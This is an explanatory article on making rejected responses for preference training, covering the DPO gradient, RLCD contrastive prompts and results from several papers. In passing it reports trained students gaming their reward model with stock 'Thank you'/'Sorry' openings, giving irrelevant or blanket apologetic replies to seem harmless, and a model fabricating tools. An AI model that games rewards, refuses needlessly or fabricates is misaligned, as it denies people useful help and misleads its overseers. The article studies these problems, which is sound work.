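# Contrastive prompts and weaker models as sources of rejected responses in preference training

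## Preference pairs and the job of the rejected response

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. This stage normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as a token-by-token update toward particular text. Preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model which responses to avoid.

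A human annotator or an AI judge usually picks the rejected response, or negative, by reading two answers and marking the worse one. This costs money, and the judgments are less reliable when the answers are close in quality. A cheaper approach is to generate a bad answer on purpose, by prompting a model to behave badly or sampling from a smaller or damaged model, and mark the output as rejected. Whether that is a good idea depends on what a rejected response does during training.

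*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sorts of mistake, using the example of a prompt that asks for a Python function returning the largest number in a list.

| Response | Result on the list −3, −1 | Result on the list 2, 5 | Role in a pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return max(xs)` | −1 | 5 | chosen |
| `return min(xs)` | −3 | 2 | possible rejected response |
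| `return max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | 5 | possible rejected response |

Both wrong functions are legitimate negatives, but the choice between them determines which part of the good answer gets reinforced. Pairing `max(xs)` with `min(xs)` pushes the model toward picking the maximum. Pairing it with `max(0, max(xs))` leaves that tendency roughly unchanged, since both responses pick the maximum, and corrects only the stray zero.

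The same holds for behavior. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) worked with a 7-billion-parameter model that, while learning to call external tools, had also learned to invent tools it did not have. In their pairs, the chosen response said that the tool was missing, and the rejected response fabricated the tool and its output. Training on these pairs cut the rate of invented tools from 90.2% to 55.8% on queries where no tool was available. To keep the model from becoming passive, they also included pairs in which the rejected response refused to use a tool that did exist. The model's score on ordinary tool tasks still fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

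### How DPO uses a pair

The most common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a replacement for a longer reinforcement-learning pipeline. It involves two models. The student is the model in training. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the student from before DPO ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs). For one pair, the loss is

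$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad
m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} .
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference policy. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ measures how far the student has moved toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one since training began. The constant $\beta$, which the developer sets, controls how strongly the objective ties the student to the reference. (Some papers fold $\beta$ into the margin, so their margins look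 ten times smaller at $\beta = 0.1$.)

The formula follows from the older pipeline by a change of variables. Suppose each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the goal is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the student's divergence from the reference. The best policy $\pi$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, leaving $\sigma(\beta m)$, and DPO maximizes the logarithm of this probability.

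What matters most for constructed negatives is the gradient:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr).
$$

The difference in the large parentheses gives the direction of the update, toward a more likely chosen response and a less likely rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights the pair and shrinks as the margin grows.

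| Margin $m$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 |

A margin of 20 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Because the log-probabilities are sums over tokens, this takes an average relative shift of only 0.08 per token when each response is 250 tokens long.

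### Every pair starts at the same weight

At the first step the student and the reference are the same model, so both ratios equal one, $m$ is zero and the weight is 0.5. Every pair starts with this weight, whatever its quality gap (how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one), and DPO is given only the order of the two responses, not the size of the gap. For example, a correct proof paired with gibberish gets the same initial weight as the same proof paired with one that has a single sign error.

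At the start, pairs differ in the direction of the update, which depends a good deal on how much the two responses overlap. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that text common to both responses contributes nearly the same gradient to each side, so most of it cancels. Across five models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a representative DPO gradient difference were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT on the chosen response alone. They add that the cancellation may weaken or vanish when the responses have nothing in common. This is a real possibility when rejected responses come from an outside source, and the update then spreads over every difference between the two texts, relevant or not.

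Easy pairs quickly lose most of their weight once training starts. Cai and colleagues trained a 14B student at $\beta = 0.1$ for one pass over 24,248 coding pairs in batches of 256, or about 95 updates, and then measured log-likelihood changes on a fixed set of 512 prompts. The average margin, which is the chosen shift minus the rejected shift, was about 10 when the rejected responses came from the student itself, 36 when they came from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size, and 53 when they came from a 3B model. A pair with exactly the average margin would have a weight of 0.28, 0.03 or 0.005, respectively.

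In a single pass each pair comes up only once, so "dropping out" means something slightly different from what the formula suggests. Training on early batches moves the margin on later pairs of the same kind before the student reaches them. If every rejected response in a dataset is bad in the same obvious way, most of the learning happens in the first few dozen batches and the rest of the data adds little. The student may still learn a lot from those first batches, so a tiny weight at the end shows that a pair has little left to contribute, not that pairs of its kind contributed little earlier.

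Over several epochs (passes over the data), the weight concentrates on the hard pairs. Sasaki and Sato tracked the cumulative weight of 1,000 pairs while fine-tuning two models of 7B and 8B. After one epoch, the top 10% of pairs held 11–12% of the total weight, which is close to an even split. They held 40–42% after two epochs and 44–52% after three. The near-even split after one epoch is consistent with the figures from Cai and colleagues, since margins have much less time to grow in a pass over 1,000 pairs than in one over 24,000.

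$\beta$ also affects the stopping point. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats a pair as finished once the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls below some threshold. The slope is largest at the start, where it equals $\beta/2$. With an illustrative threshold of 0.001, a pair finishes at a margin of about 46 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 220 when $\beta$ is 0.01. When $\beta$ is below 0.002, the slope starts below the threshold, so the pair counts as finished from the start. Advice about how easy a negative can be may therefore not apply at a different $\beta$.

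The margin can grow without any improvement in the chosen response if the rejected one becomes less likely. This matters for negatives that are easy to suppress. Mouiche (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, notes that strongly suppressing the rejected response stops the learning signal on both responses, because they share a single weight. In Cai and colleagues' 3B run, the rejected responses lost 63 units of log-likelihood while the chosen ones lost 10, so the whole margin came from suppression.

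Inverted pairs, whose rejected response is actually the better one, behave in the opposite way. If the rest of the data moves the student toward good answers, the margin on an inverted pair goes negative and its weight rises above 0.5, reaching 0.88 at a margin of −20. DPO can't distinguish an inverted pair from a hard one. If a dataset consists of very easy pairs and a few inverted ones, the inverted pairs could therefore account for a disproportionate share of the updates late in training.

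### The same pairs as data for a reward model

An older alternative to DPO uses preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Reinforcement learning then samples new responses from the student, scores them and trains the student to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with preference pairs generated from opposed prompts.

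The rejected response has a less direct role here. It helps determine the scoring function, but no step lowers its likelihood in the student. Crude rejected responses can still do damage, because a reward model trained only to separate good answers from terrible ones is likely to be poor at ranking the passable answers that the student actually writes.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

A response is on-policy if the student produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. In the original DPO recipe, both responses come from the SFT model that also serves as the reference, so both start out on-policy. The student then changes during training while the data stay fixed, which is why Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, count responses from the current model or a recent checkpoint as on-policy. For pairs taken from a public dataset, where the original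 SFT model may be unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference. This reduces the mismatch for chosen responses but does little for rejected responses written by another model.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on hallucination, uses a different definition of on-policy: a response counts if the reference gives it a non-trivial probability, whoever wrote it. The paper also argues that the gradient vanishes for chosen responses that the reference would almost never produce. This cannot be true at the start of training, because the student and the reference then give each response the same probability, so the ratio is one and the weight is 0.5. It could become true later if the student's probability rises far above the reference's.

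The probability-based definition is still useful, because the source of a response can be a poor guide to how likely the student is to produce it. A student instructed to answer badly may write an answer it would hardly ever give under the plain prompt, which is the prompt DPO uses when scoring that answer. A smaller model can also write something the student would plausibly have written.

Researchers disagree about how much on-policy data matters. *CroCo* (2026) directly compared training a 9B student on a different 3B model's answers with training it on its own. The 3B model's answers improved the student by at most 1.7 points over its baseline and often not at all, while its own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings. But the 3B model supplied all the preference data in that test, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the rejected responses come from another model, which is the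 usual arrangement with smaller-model negatives.

### Judged labels and labels by construction

How responses are labeled is a separate choice from where they come from. A judged label comes from a person or system that examines the two responses. For example, in the on-policy experiments of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), the current model answers each prompt twice and PairRM, a model trained to rank responses, picks the winner. A label by construction depends on how the response was produced, so no scoring is needed. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts common preference datasets along these lines, describes the simplest version, in which the response from the model with the higher overall ranking is always the chosen one.

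Judged labels can be arbitrary because two samples from one model under one prompt are often about equally good. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a user wants help spreading an insult about someone, and both sampled replies help. The judge, a LLaMA-7B model, gave one reply a 0.577 probability of being better and the other 0.422. About 60% of their judged pairs had an even smaller margin. LLaMA-7B is a very weak judge by current standards. A better one would make fewer arbitrary choices, but it would still have little basis for choosing between responses that barely differ.

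Labels by construction avoid this by making the responses differ, without needing a judge to compare them. But no one checks the individual pairs, and a pair is mislabeled when the weaker source writes the better answer, as it sometimes does. Developers can add a check where a mechanical test exists. Cai and colleagues, for example, kept a rejected program only if it failed at least one unit test and a chosen program only if it had passed verification. Most of what people want preference data for, such as tone, helpfulness or good judgment, has no such test.

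Three sources of constructed negatives have enough evidence behind them to assess. The first is a pair of opposed prompts, one requesting a good answer and the other a bad one, with the prompt determining the label. The second is a smaller model, which answers the plain prompt as well as it can, on the assumption that a larger model's answer will be better. The third is a capable model whose answers are made worse by damaging either the model or the information it receives.

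For each source of rejected responses, a developer needs to know whether the quality gap can be controlled and whether the responses resemble the student's own mistakes closely enough to teach it anything useful. If the gap is too wide, the pairs are so easy that they stop affecting training after a few dozen updates, and if it is too narrow, the assumed label is often wrong.

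## Two opposed prompts to one model: the RLCD procedure

RLCD is the simplest form of contrastive prompting, which uses opposed prompts to generate the two responses in a pair. Yang and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-7B, a base model with no instruction tuning. A base model only continues text, so to get a bad answer they had to write a transcript that a bad answer would naturally continue.

### From a conversation to a trained model

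RLCD starts with conversations that end just before the assistant replies. Yang and colleagues had about 40,000 for each of three tasks: harmlessness (where many conversations contain offensive or unethical requests), helpfulness, and writing a story outline. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write two versions of the prompt $p$: a positive prompt $p_+$ that encourages the attribute in question and a negative prompt $p_-$ that discourages it.
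2. Sample one response from each, $o_+$ and $o_-$.
3. Mark $o_+$ as chosen and $o_-$ as rejected without reading either.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on these pairs as a preference model, which is a reward model under another name.
5. Train the student against the preference model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the student in small steps.

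For the user who wanted help spreading an insult, $o_+$ was a warning that this was a bad idea and could seriously damage the person's life, and $o_-$ was an instruction to go ahead.

The two prompts differ by a short description in parentheses, which sits after the word "Assistant" and before the colon where the model starts writing. For helpfulness there is a single pair, "giving a helpful response" and "giving an unhelpful response". For harmlessness Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs and picked one at random each time. Some of them are:

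| Description in the positive prompt | Description in the negative prompt |
| --- | --- |
| harmless, helpful response | harmful, unhelpful response |
| law-abiding, ethical response | illegal, unethical response |
| inoffensive response | offensive response |
| thoughtful response | thoughtless response |
| simulating a very kind person | simulating a really evil person |

If the conversation already contains assistant turns, RLCD labels them with the opposite of the description used for the final response. In $p_+$, which ends by announcing a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response", the earlier assistant turns are labelled "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", and $p_-$ reverses the labels. Yang and colleagues did this to increase the contrast between the two outputs. They don't explain why it should help, but a plausible reason is that base models tend to continue whatever pattern they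 find. Changing the label from "toxic" to "inoffensive" signals a visible change of tone, while a uniform label would encourage the model to continue in the same tone. The text of the earlier turns doesn't change, so at least one of the two prompts misdescribes them, but this is harmless because a base model only needs the label as a cue.

Later methods state the request more directly. For instance, *Just Say What You Want* (2024) asks the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score.

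### Two rules for writing the prompts

The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute. The two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible, because the preference model learns from every difference between their responses. If the negative prompt were also more casual, or in another format, its responses would probably pick up those traits. The preference model could then rely on a shortcut, a feature such as length or style that separates chosen from rejected responses but is not the quality the developer wants to teach.

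Yang and colleagues found that matching the wording of the two prompts often deserved more effort than strengthening the contrast, because a few words in parentheses already changed the outputs a lot. They matched the wording less strictly for story outlines. The good prompt starts the reply with a phrase such as "Here is a possible outline", while the bad prompts start it with "Here is a very generic outline" or with an apology that the premise is difficult and an offer to outline a different topic. Both sides share the "1." that starts the numbered list. The bad openings also control whether the rejected response is dull or off-topic, which the word "unhelpful" doesn't.

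Similar prompts don't guarantee similar responses, however. In one of the published helpfulness pairs, the user asks for the plot of the film *Gone Girl*. The model responds to the positive prompt with a full paragraph of plot, partly invented, and to the negative prompt with a claim to have forgotten it and a question about whether Rosamund Pike was in the film. Unhelpful answers are often short, even when the prompts are closely matched. On helpfulness prompts, the student trained on LLaMA-7B's RLCD pairs also wrote longer answers, averaging 118 tokens against 35 for the main baseline. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be more helpful. That may be true, but a preference model can't learn the difference between length and helpfulness from pairs like the *Gone Girl* one.

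### The case against scoring two ordinary samples

The main baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. RLAIF samples two responses from the same prompt and asks a language model which is better. Yang and colleagues used the same model to write and judge the responses, with the judge's probabilities as soft labels.

The RLCD paper argues for giving up many response pairs that are close in quality to get labels that are right more often. Training examples near a classifier's decision boundary are usually the most informative, so close pairs should be useful if their labels are right. But a weak judge labels them almost at random, so the most informative examples also have the noisiest labels.

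RLCD also saves computation, because the judge in RLAIF has to read both responses together, which takes an extra pass and a longer context.

### What the theory assumes and predicts

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues analyze this trade-off with a simplified model. Each response $o$ has a true amount $A(o)$ of the attribute, such as harmlessness. For responses to a prompt $p$, $A(o)$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu(p)$ and standard deviation 1. In RLAIF, both responses come from the same distribution. The judge's estimate of each amount has an independent normal error, also with standard deviation 1, and the judge picks the response with the higher estimate. It is right 75% of the time overall, but only 52.8% of the time when the true amounts differ by at most 0.2.

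RLCD has no judge. Its label is correct whenever $o_+$ really is better than $o_-$, which depends on how far apart the prompts push the two distributions. Let $\Delta = \mu(p_+) - \mu(p_-)$. The difference between the two responses is then normal with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$
P(\text{label correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\Delta = 0$ the label is a coin flip, and as $\Delta$ grows the accuracy approaches 1.

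One would expect the prompt label to be useless on close pairs, since it ignores what the responses actually contain. But at $\Delta = 3$ Yang and colleagues get 57.4% on pairs that differ by at most 0.2, which is better than the judge. The reason is that a close pair is an unusual event when the prompts are far apart. Either $o_+$ came out a little ahead or $o_-$ did, and the second outcome is the bigger surprise. For a pair whose true difference has size $d$, Bayes' rule gives

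$$
P(o_+ \text{ is better} \mid \text{difference of size } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta d}} .
$$

At $d = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 3$, this is 0.574. The table compares the judge with prompt labels at two values of $\Delta$. The 75%, 52.8% and 57.4% figures come from the appendix, and the other entries follow from the same assumptions.

| | RLAIF judge | Prompt label, $\Delta = 1$ | Prompt label, $\Delta = 3$ |
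| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, all pairs | 75% | 76% | 98% |
| Correct labels, pairs within 0.2 | 52.8% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Share of pairs within 0.2 | 11% | 9% | 1% |

Close pairs become rarer as the labels get cleaner, as the bottom row shows. At $\Delta = 3$, close pairs have better labels but have nearly disappeared from the dataset. At $\Delta = 1$, most of them remain, but the prompt label has no advantage over this judge.

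Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and checked how often it agreed with each method's labels. The resulting accuracies suggest that the real prompts were far from $\Delta = 3$.

| Source of the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF judge, 7B | 44% | 56% |
| RLCD prompt, 7B | 54% | 68% |
| RLAIF judge, 30B | 46% | 66% |
| RLCD prompt, 30B | 60% | 74% |

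At face value, 68% corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 0.7, and 54% to less than 0.2. The true values are probably higher, because the reward model's own errors pull these figures toward 50%. Still, the published pairs contain plenty of noise. In one, a user asks what else would work for nachos, and the labels are reversed. The "helpful" reply is "What is your purpose?", while the "unhelpful" one suggests nacho chips.

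The theory doesn't explain the 44% and 46%, because a judge with independent random errors can't do worse than chance on average. The judge must have had a systematic bias toward the wrong response. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small base model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. Some of their harmlessness questions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. In both cases, part of RLCD's advantage came from a defect in the judge that the theory leaves out and that a better judge might not have.

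In the appendix, Yang and colleagues also advise making the descriptions milder as the model grows, but they did not test this and used identical descriptions at 7B and 30B. Larger models probably have less random variation in both writing and judging, so the same pair of prompts would produce easier pairs relative to that variation.

### Results from 2023

The student was LLaMA-7B in every experiment. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the pairs and, for RLAIF, also judged them. The other baseline was context distillation, which fine-tunes the student on the $o_+$ responses alone. For each task, human annotators compared 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs. In the table, the first number in each cell is RLCD's average human score, where 4.5 is a tie, and the second is how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD.

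| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF, 7B pairs | 5.62 / 84.8% | 4.64 / 71.0% | 5.88 / 85.4% | 5.97 / 78.5% |
| Context distillation, 7B pairs | 4.51 / 69.7% | 4.69 / 67.7% | 5.73 / 89.5% | 5.67 / 71.8% |
| RLAIF, 30B pairs | 4.71 / 60.3% | 4.50 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 47.8% | 4.76 / 35.9% |
| Context distillation, 30B pairs | 4.80 / 64.5% | 4.88 / 69.3% | 5.72 / 74.9% | 5.78 / 62.2% |

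RLCD easily beats RLAIF when a 7B model generates the preference pairs. When a 30B model generates them, human annotators see little difference between the methods. On outlines from this 30B comparison, GPT-4 prefers RLAIF by almost two to one, while the annotators slightly prefer RLCD. The annotators and GPT-4 agree on only 59% of the examples, so neither preference is very reliable.

The comparison with context distillation is more useful for deciding whether to produce rejected responses at all, because context distillation uses the same good answers and no bad ones. RLCD is clearly better on helpfulness and outlines, but on harmlessness with 7B pairs the human scores are nearly equal, at 4.51 and 4.49. RLCD also trains with reinforcement learning, while context distillation uses plain imitation, so the rejected responses can't be credited with all of RLCD's advantage.

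Two control experiments point to the contrast between prompts as the cause of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF at 7B. RLAIF's soft labels were often close to 50–50, so Yang and colleagues tried a version that rounds them to a definite choice. RLCD still won 85.3% of GPT-4's harmlessness comparisons. They also gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both of its samples, to test whether the encouraging words were responsible, and RLCD won 81.2%.

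They also tested the preference models directly, on 2,000 pairs with human labels.

| Agreement with human labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

RLCD's 52.4% agreement with humans on harmlessness is higher than RLAIF's 35.6%, but barely better than guessing. The RLAIF model's choices tracked harmlessness, but in the wrong direction, since reversing all of them would have given 64.4%. Agreement with humans was also a poor predictor of the final result. RLAIF's 30B preference model was below chance on harmlessness, yet it produced a student that Yang and colleagues considered reasonably harmless.

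When Yang and colleagues added a few worked examples to the 30B judge's prompt, the resulting preference model's agreement rose to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's. GPT-4 then preferred the RLAIF student on harmlessness, 57.9% to 42.1%, and the RLCD student on helpfulness, 56.9% to 43.1%. The RLAIF student had mostly learned to give one reply, an apology that it wasn't sure how to help, even to a person who had just mentioned their flight to Atlanta.

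### Keeping the responses and changing the labels

The methods in these comparisons differ in both their responses and their labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses and had the RLAIF judge relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the original prompt-based labels to the one trained with the judge's labels.

| Model that wrote and judged the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
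| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the model could write a worse answer when prompted to, but could not identify the worse answer afterward. At 30B, labels based on the prompts and labels from the model acting as judge were roughly equal on three measures, and the judge's labels were clearly better for outlines.

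Most of these figures are close to the ones for ordinary RLAIF. On harmlessness at 7B, RLCD won 86.0% against the rescored pairs and 84.8% against RLAIF. For outlines at 30B, it won 36.4% and 35.9%. Apparently it made little difference, with either a good judge or a bad one, whether the judge was labeling contrasting responses or two ordinary samples. RLCD's advantage in 2023 therefore came mostly from how it labeled the pairs, and it was largest where the judge was weakest.

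Judges have improved much more than labeling by prompt has. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, measured how often several judges agreed with human annotators on pairs that Llama2-7B had written under contrasting prompts. Llama2-7B agreed 56.8% of the time, Llama2-70B 66.2% and GPT-4 87.4%. When a judge is right more often than the prompt, accepting the prompt's label unchecked keeps errors that the judge would have caught.

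The opposed prompts can still be useful for writing the responses. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the labels from the prompts with those from a judge, and one cautious way is to keep a pair only when the two labels agree. They also point out that with a strong judge, a developer could instead make the two responses closer together than they would be by chance, and get hard pairs with reliable labels. Other methods drop the opposed prompts and rely entirely on scoring. *West-of-N* (2024), for example, uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of many responses to a prompt. Its reported gains in reward-model quality are larger than those from RLAIF or from the pairs that the RLCD project released.

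Labeling by prompt is still useful when judging responses is expensive or unreliable, as with very long outputs. It also suits a quick first experiment because it needs only one model and no scoring code.

### Easy rewards

RLCD was sensitive to small hints in its prompts, and some of them backfired. In early experiments, several descriptions mentioned politeness, and the student soon learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". The preference model had learned the easiest feature that separated the two sides, and PPO then trained the student to produce it. Yang and colleagues removed many of the mentions of politeness, though they note that such openings do make a response trivially more harmless, so the preference model was not exactly wrong to favor them.

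A narrower set of prompts caused a more serious failure. Yang and colleagues reran the harmlessness task with four prompt pairs that mentioned only harm (for instance, "harmless response" and "harmful response"). The student often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, which are about the safest replies an assistant can give to a toxic exchange. GPT-4 still preferred this student to the untrained model in 80.8% of comparisons because it was judging only harmlessness, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the problem.

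In the main experiment, 3 of the 16 positive descriptions also ask for a helpful response, and the annotators rated the student at least as helpful as the baselines on the same conversations. A small share of broader prompts may be enough to prevent irrelevant answers, but the other descriptions had also changed, and nobody tested how many broader prompts are needed.

Even the main 7B student was repetitive on harmlessness. Only 66% of the three-word sequences in a sample of its output were distinct, compared with 97% for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues attribute the low figure to repeated wording in the student's refusals. When a 30B model generated the preference pairs, the figure was 91%.

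### RLCD pairs with DPO

Yang and colleagues did not test DPO and listed it as future work. DPO could give different results because, unlike the method they used, it trains directly on the rejected responses.

The closest test comes from Liu and colleagues, who generated pairs with RLCD's own descriptions, using Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B after instruction tuning. They added a score that measures how strongly each pair reflects its prompts:

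$$
R = \log\frac{\pi(o_+ \mid p_+)}{\pi(o_+ \mid p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(o_- \mid p_+)}{\pi(o_- \mid p_-)} .
$$

The score $R$ is high when each response is much likelier under its own prompt than under the opposite one. The DPO loss uses $R$ to set a target for the margin $m$ and becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \beta_1 R)$, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta_1 = 0.2$ and $R$ limited to the range from −40 to 40. A pair's starting weight is $\sigma(0.2R)$ instead of the usual 0.5, so it is 0.12 at $R = -10$ and 0.88 at $R = 10$. Pairs that look inverted therefore have little influence at first. The pairs with the clearest contrast have the most, and their weight stays above 0.5 until the margin reaches $2R$.

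The sign of $R$ agreed with GPT-4 on 77.4% of the 7B model's pairs, compared with 55.5% when the same model was asked in words which response was better. Much of that improvement probably comes from the prompt label itself. Each response was sampled under the prompt that favors it, so $R$ is positive on average by design, and its sign often just picks the positive prompt's response. The score was almost useless on responses from other sources, where agreement fell to 53.8%.

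In GPT-4's comparisons on a safety dataset, the full method beat plain DPO on RLCD pairs, which omits the score, by 30% to 17%, with ties in the rest. It beat a version that used PPO instead of DPO by 42% to 15%. The smaller margin over plain DPO suggests that DPO works at least as well as PPO here, although Liu and colleagues did not compare those two versions directly. The full method also beat a version that drew both responses from the same prompt, by 53% to 24%, so contrasting prompts still helped after the switch to DPO.

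In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used RLCD and RLAIF as baselines for a 70B student. On average scores from an outside reward model, RLCD beat RLAIF on helpfulness (52.8 to 45.3) and on one harmlessness dataset (59.2 to 56.4), but did worse on a second safety dataset (53.8 to 59.2). Because the study used weak 7B and 8B teachers to supervise a stronger student, it is poor evidence about RLAIF with a good judge.

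Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the least favorable result in *PopAlign*. They used RLCD's approach to write the pairs with Yi-34B-Chat, then trained the smaller Yi-6B-Chat on them with DPO. Each score is a win rate against the paper's own method, which mixes six ways of building pairs.

| Training of Yi-6B-Chat | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| RLAIF | 49.5 | 34.5 |
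| Context distillation | 43.4 | 31.9 |
| RLCD | 35.9 | 47.2 |

RLCD made the student much more helpful but noticeably less harmless than before training. The good responses seem to account for some of the lost harmlessness, since imitating them alone lowered it by 5 points. The rejected responses may account for the rest. Yi-34B-Chat had already learned to behave well, so it may sometimes have refused when a prompt told it to be harmful. Those refusals would have gone into the dataset as rejected responses, and DPO would have trained the student to avoid them. Wang and colleagues did not check for this. LLaMA-7B hardly posed this risk because it had no safety training.

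## Asking an instruction-tuned model for a worse answer

RLCD used a base model, which writes an unhelpful reply because the transcript leads up to one. An instruction-tuned model treats "give an unhelpful response" as a request. Its developers have usually trained it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests, so it may not write the bad answer it was asked for.

Refusing a harmful request does the most damage, because the refusal is the better answer but is labeled as rejected. If the model complies but adds a warning, the student learns to avoid the warning along with the harmful content. The response may also open with a label such as "Here is an unhelpful answer", and DPO can then separate the chosen and rejected responses by suppressing an opening that the student would never have written. Other responses are exaggerated, with rude or absurd answers where a real mistake would be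 small.

### How often the bad answer fails to be bad

Published counts of refusals, warnings and announced faults are hard to find. The nearest measurement is in *PopAlign*, where Wang and colleagues checked how often a judge preferred the response they had marked as chosen. They built pairs in six ways, three of them by prompting Yi-34B-Chat, and had GPT-4 and PairRM judge a sample of 200.

| Difference between the two sides | GPT-4 agrees | PairRM agrees |
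| --- | --- | --- |
| A label before the reply, such as "(good response)" or "(bad response)" | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Worked examples of good or bad answers | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| An instruction to plan a good or bad answer first | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| A 34B model against a 6B model | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| A higher-ranked model against a lower-ranked one of similar size | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| A revised answer against the first draft | 55.5% | 50.5% |

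GPT-4 could also rate a pair as a tie, so the 24.5% of label-based pairs it did not confirm include both ties and pairs where it preferred the response meant to be worse. PairRM's 56.5% is barely distinguishable from chance at this sample size. Planning scored much higher with both judges. Wang and colleagues think that a label or a fixed set of examples produces the same sort of bad answer to every question, while a plan tailors the flaw to each question.

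Their published samples, which they did not select for quality, show some of what went wrong. The labels seem to have had little effect on Yi-34B-Chat's responses. When asked for the currency of the Comoros, it named the Comorian franc in both responses, briefly in the chosen one and with some background in the rejected one. Another pair consists of two competent outlines, one of what customers want from a business and the other of what companies aim for. None of the three label-based samples contains a refusal or a warning, and in all three the "bad" answer is close to an ordinary one.

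The worked examples had a stronger effect, but the model copied their tone. One example describes Newton's laws as "just some rules about stuff moving and stopping", and the rejected reply to a question about Six Flags says the company just wants "to build roller coasters and make money". In another pair, the rejected response may be the better one. The chosen plan for a cultural festival cites percentages from reports that look invented, while the rejected plan explains which surveys would supply the numbers.

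Planning produced more believable faults. In one rejected response, the model tells a programmer that JavaScript's `null` and `undefined` are interchangeable, though the chosen response also wrongly claims that a strict comparison treats the two as equal. Applying the same standard of a good answer to every request can reverse the labels. In another pair, the user asks for a short *incorrect* summary of a passage. The chosen summary is accurate and the rejected one adds a false claim, so the rejected response is closer to what the user wanted.

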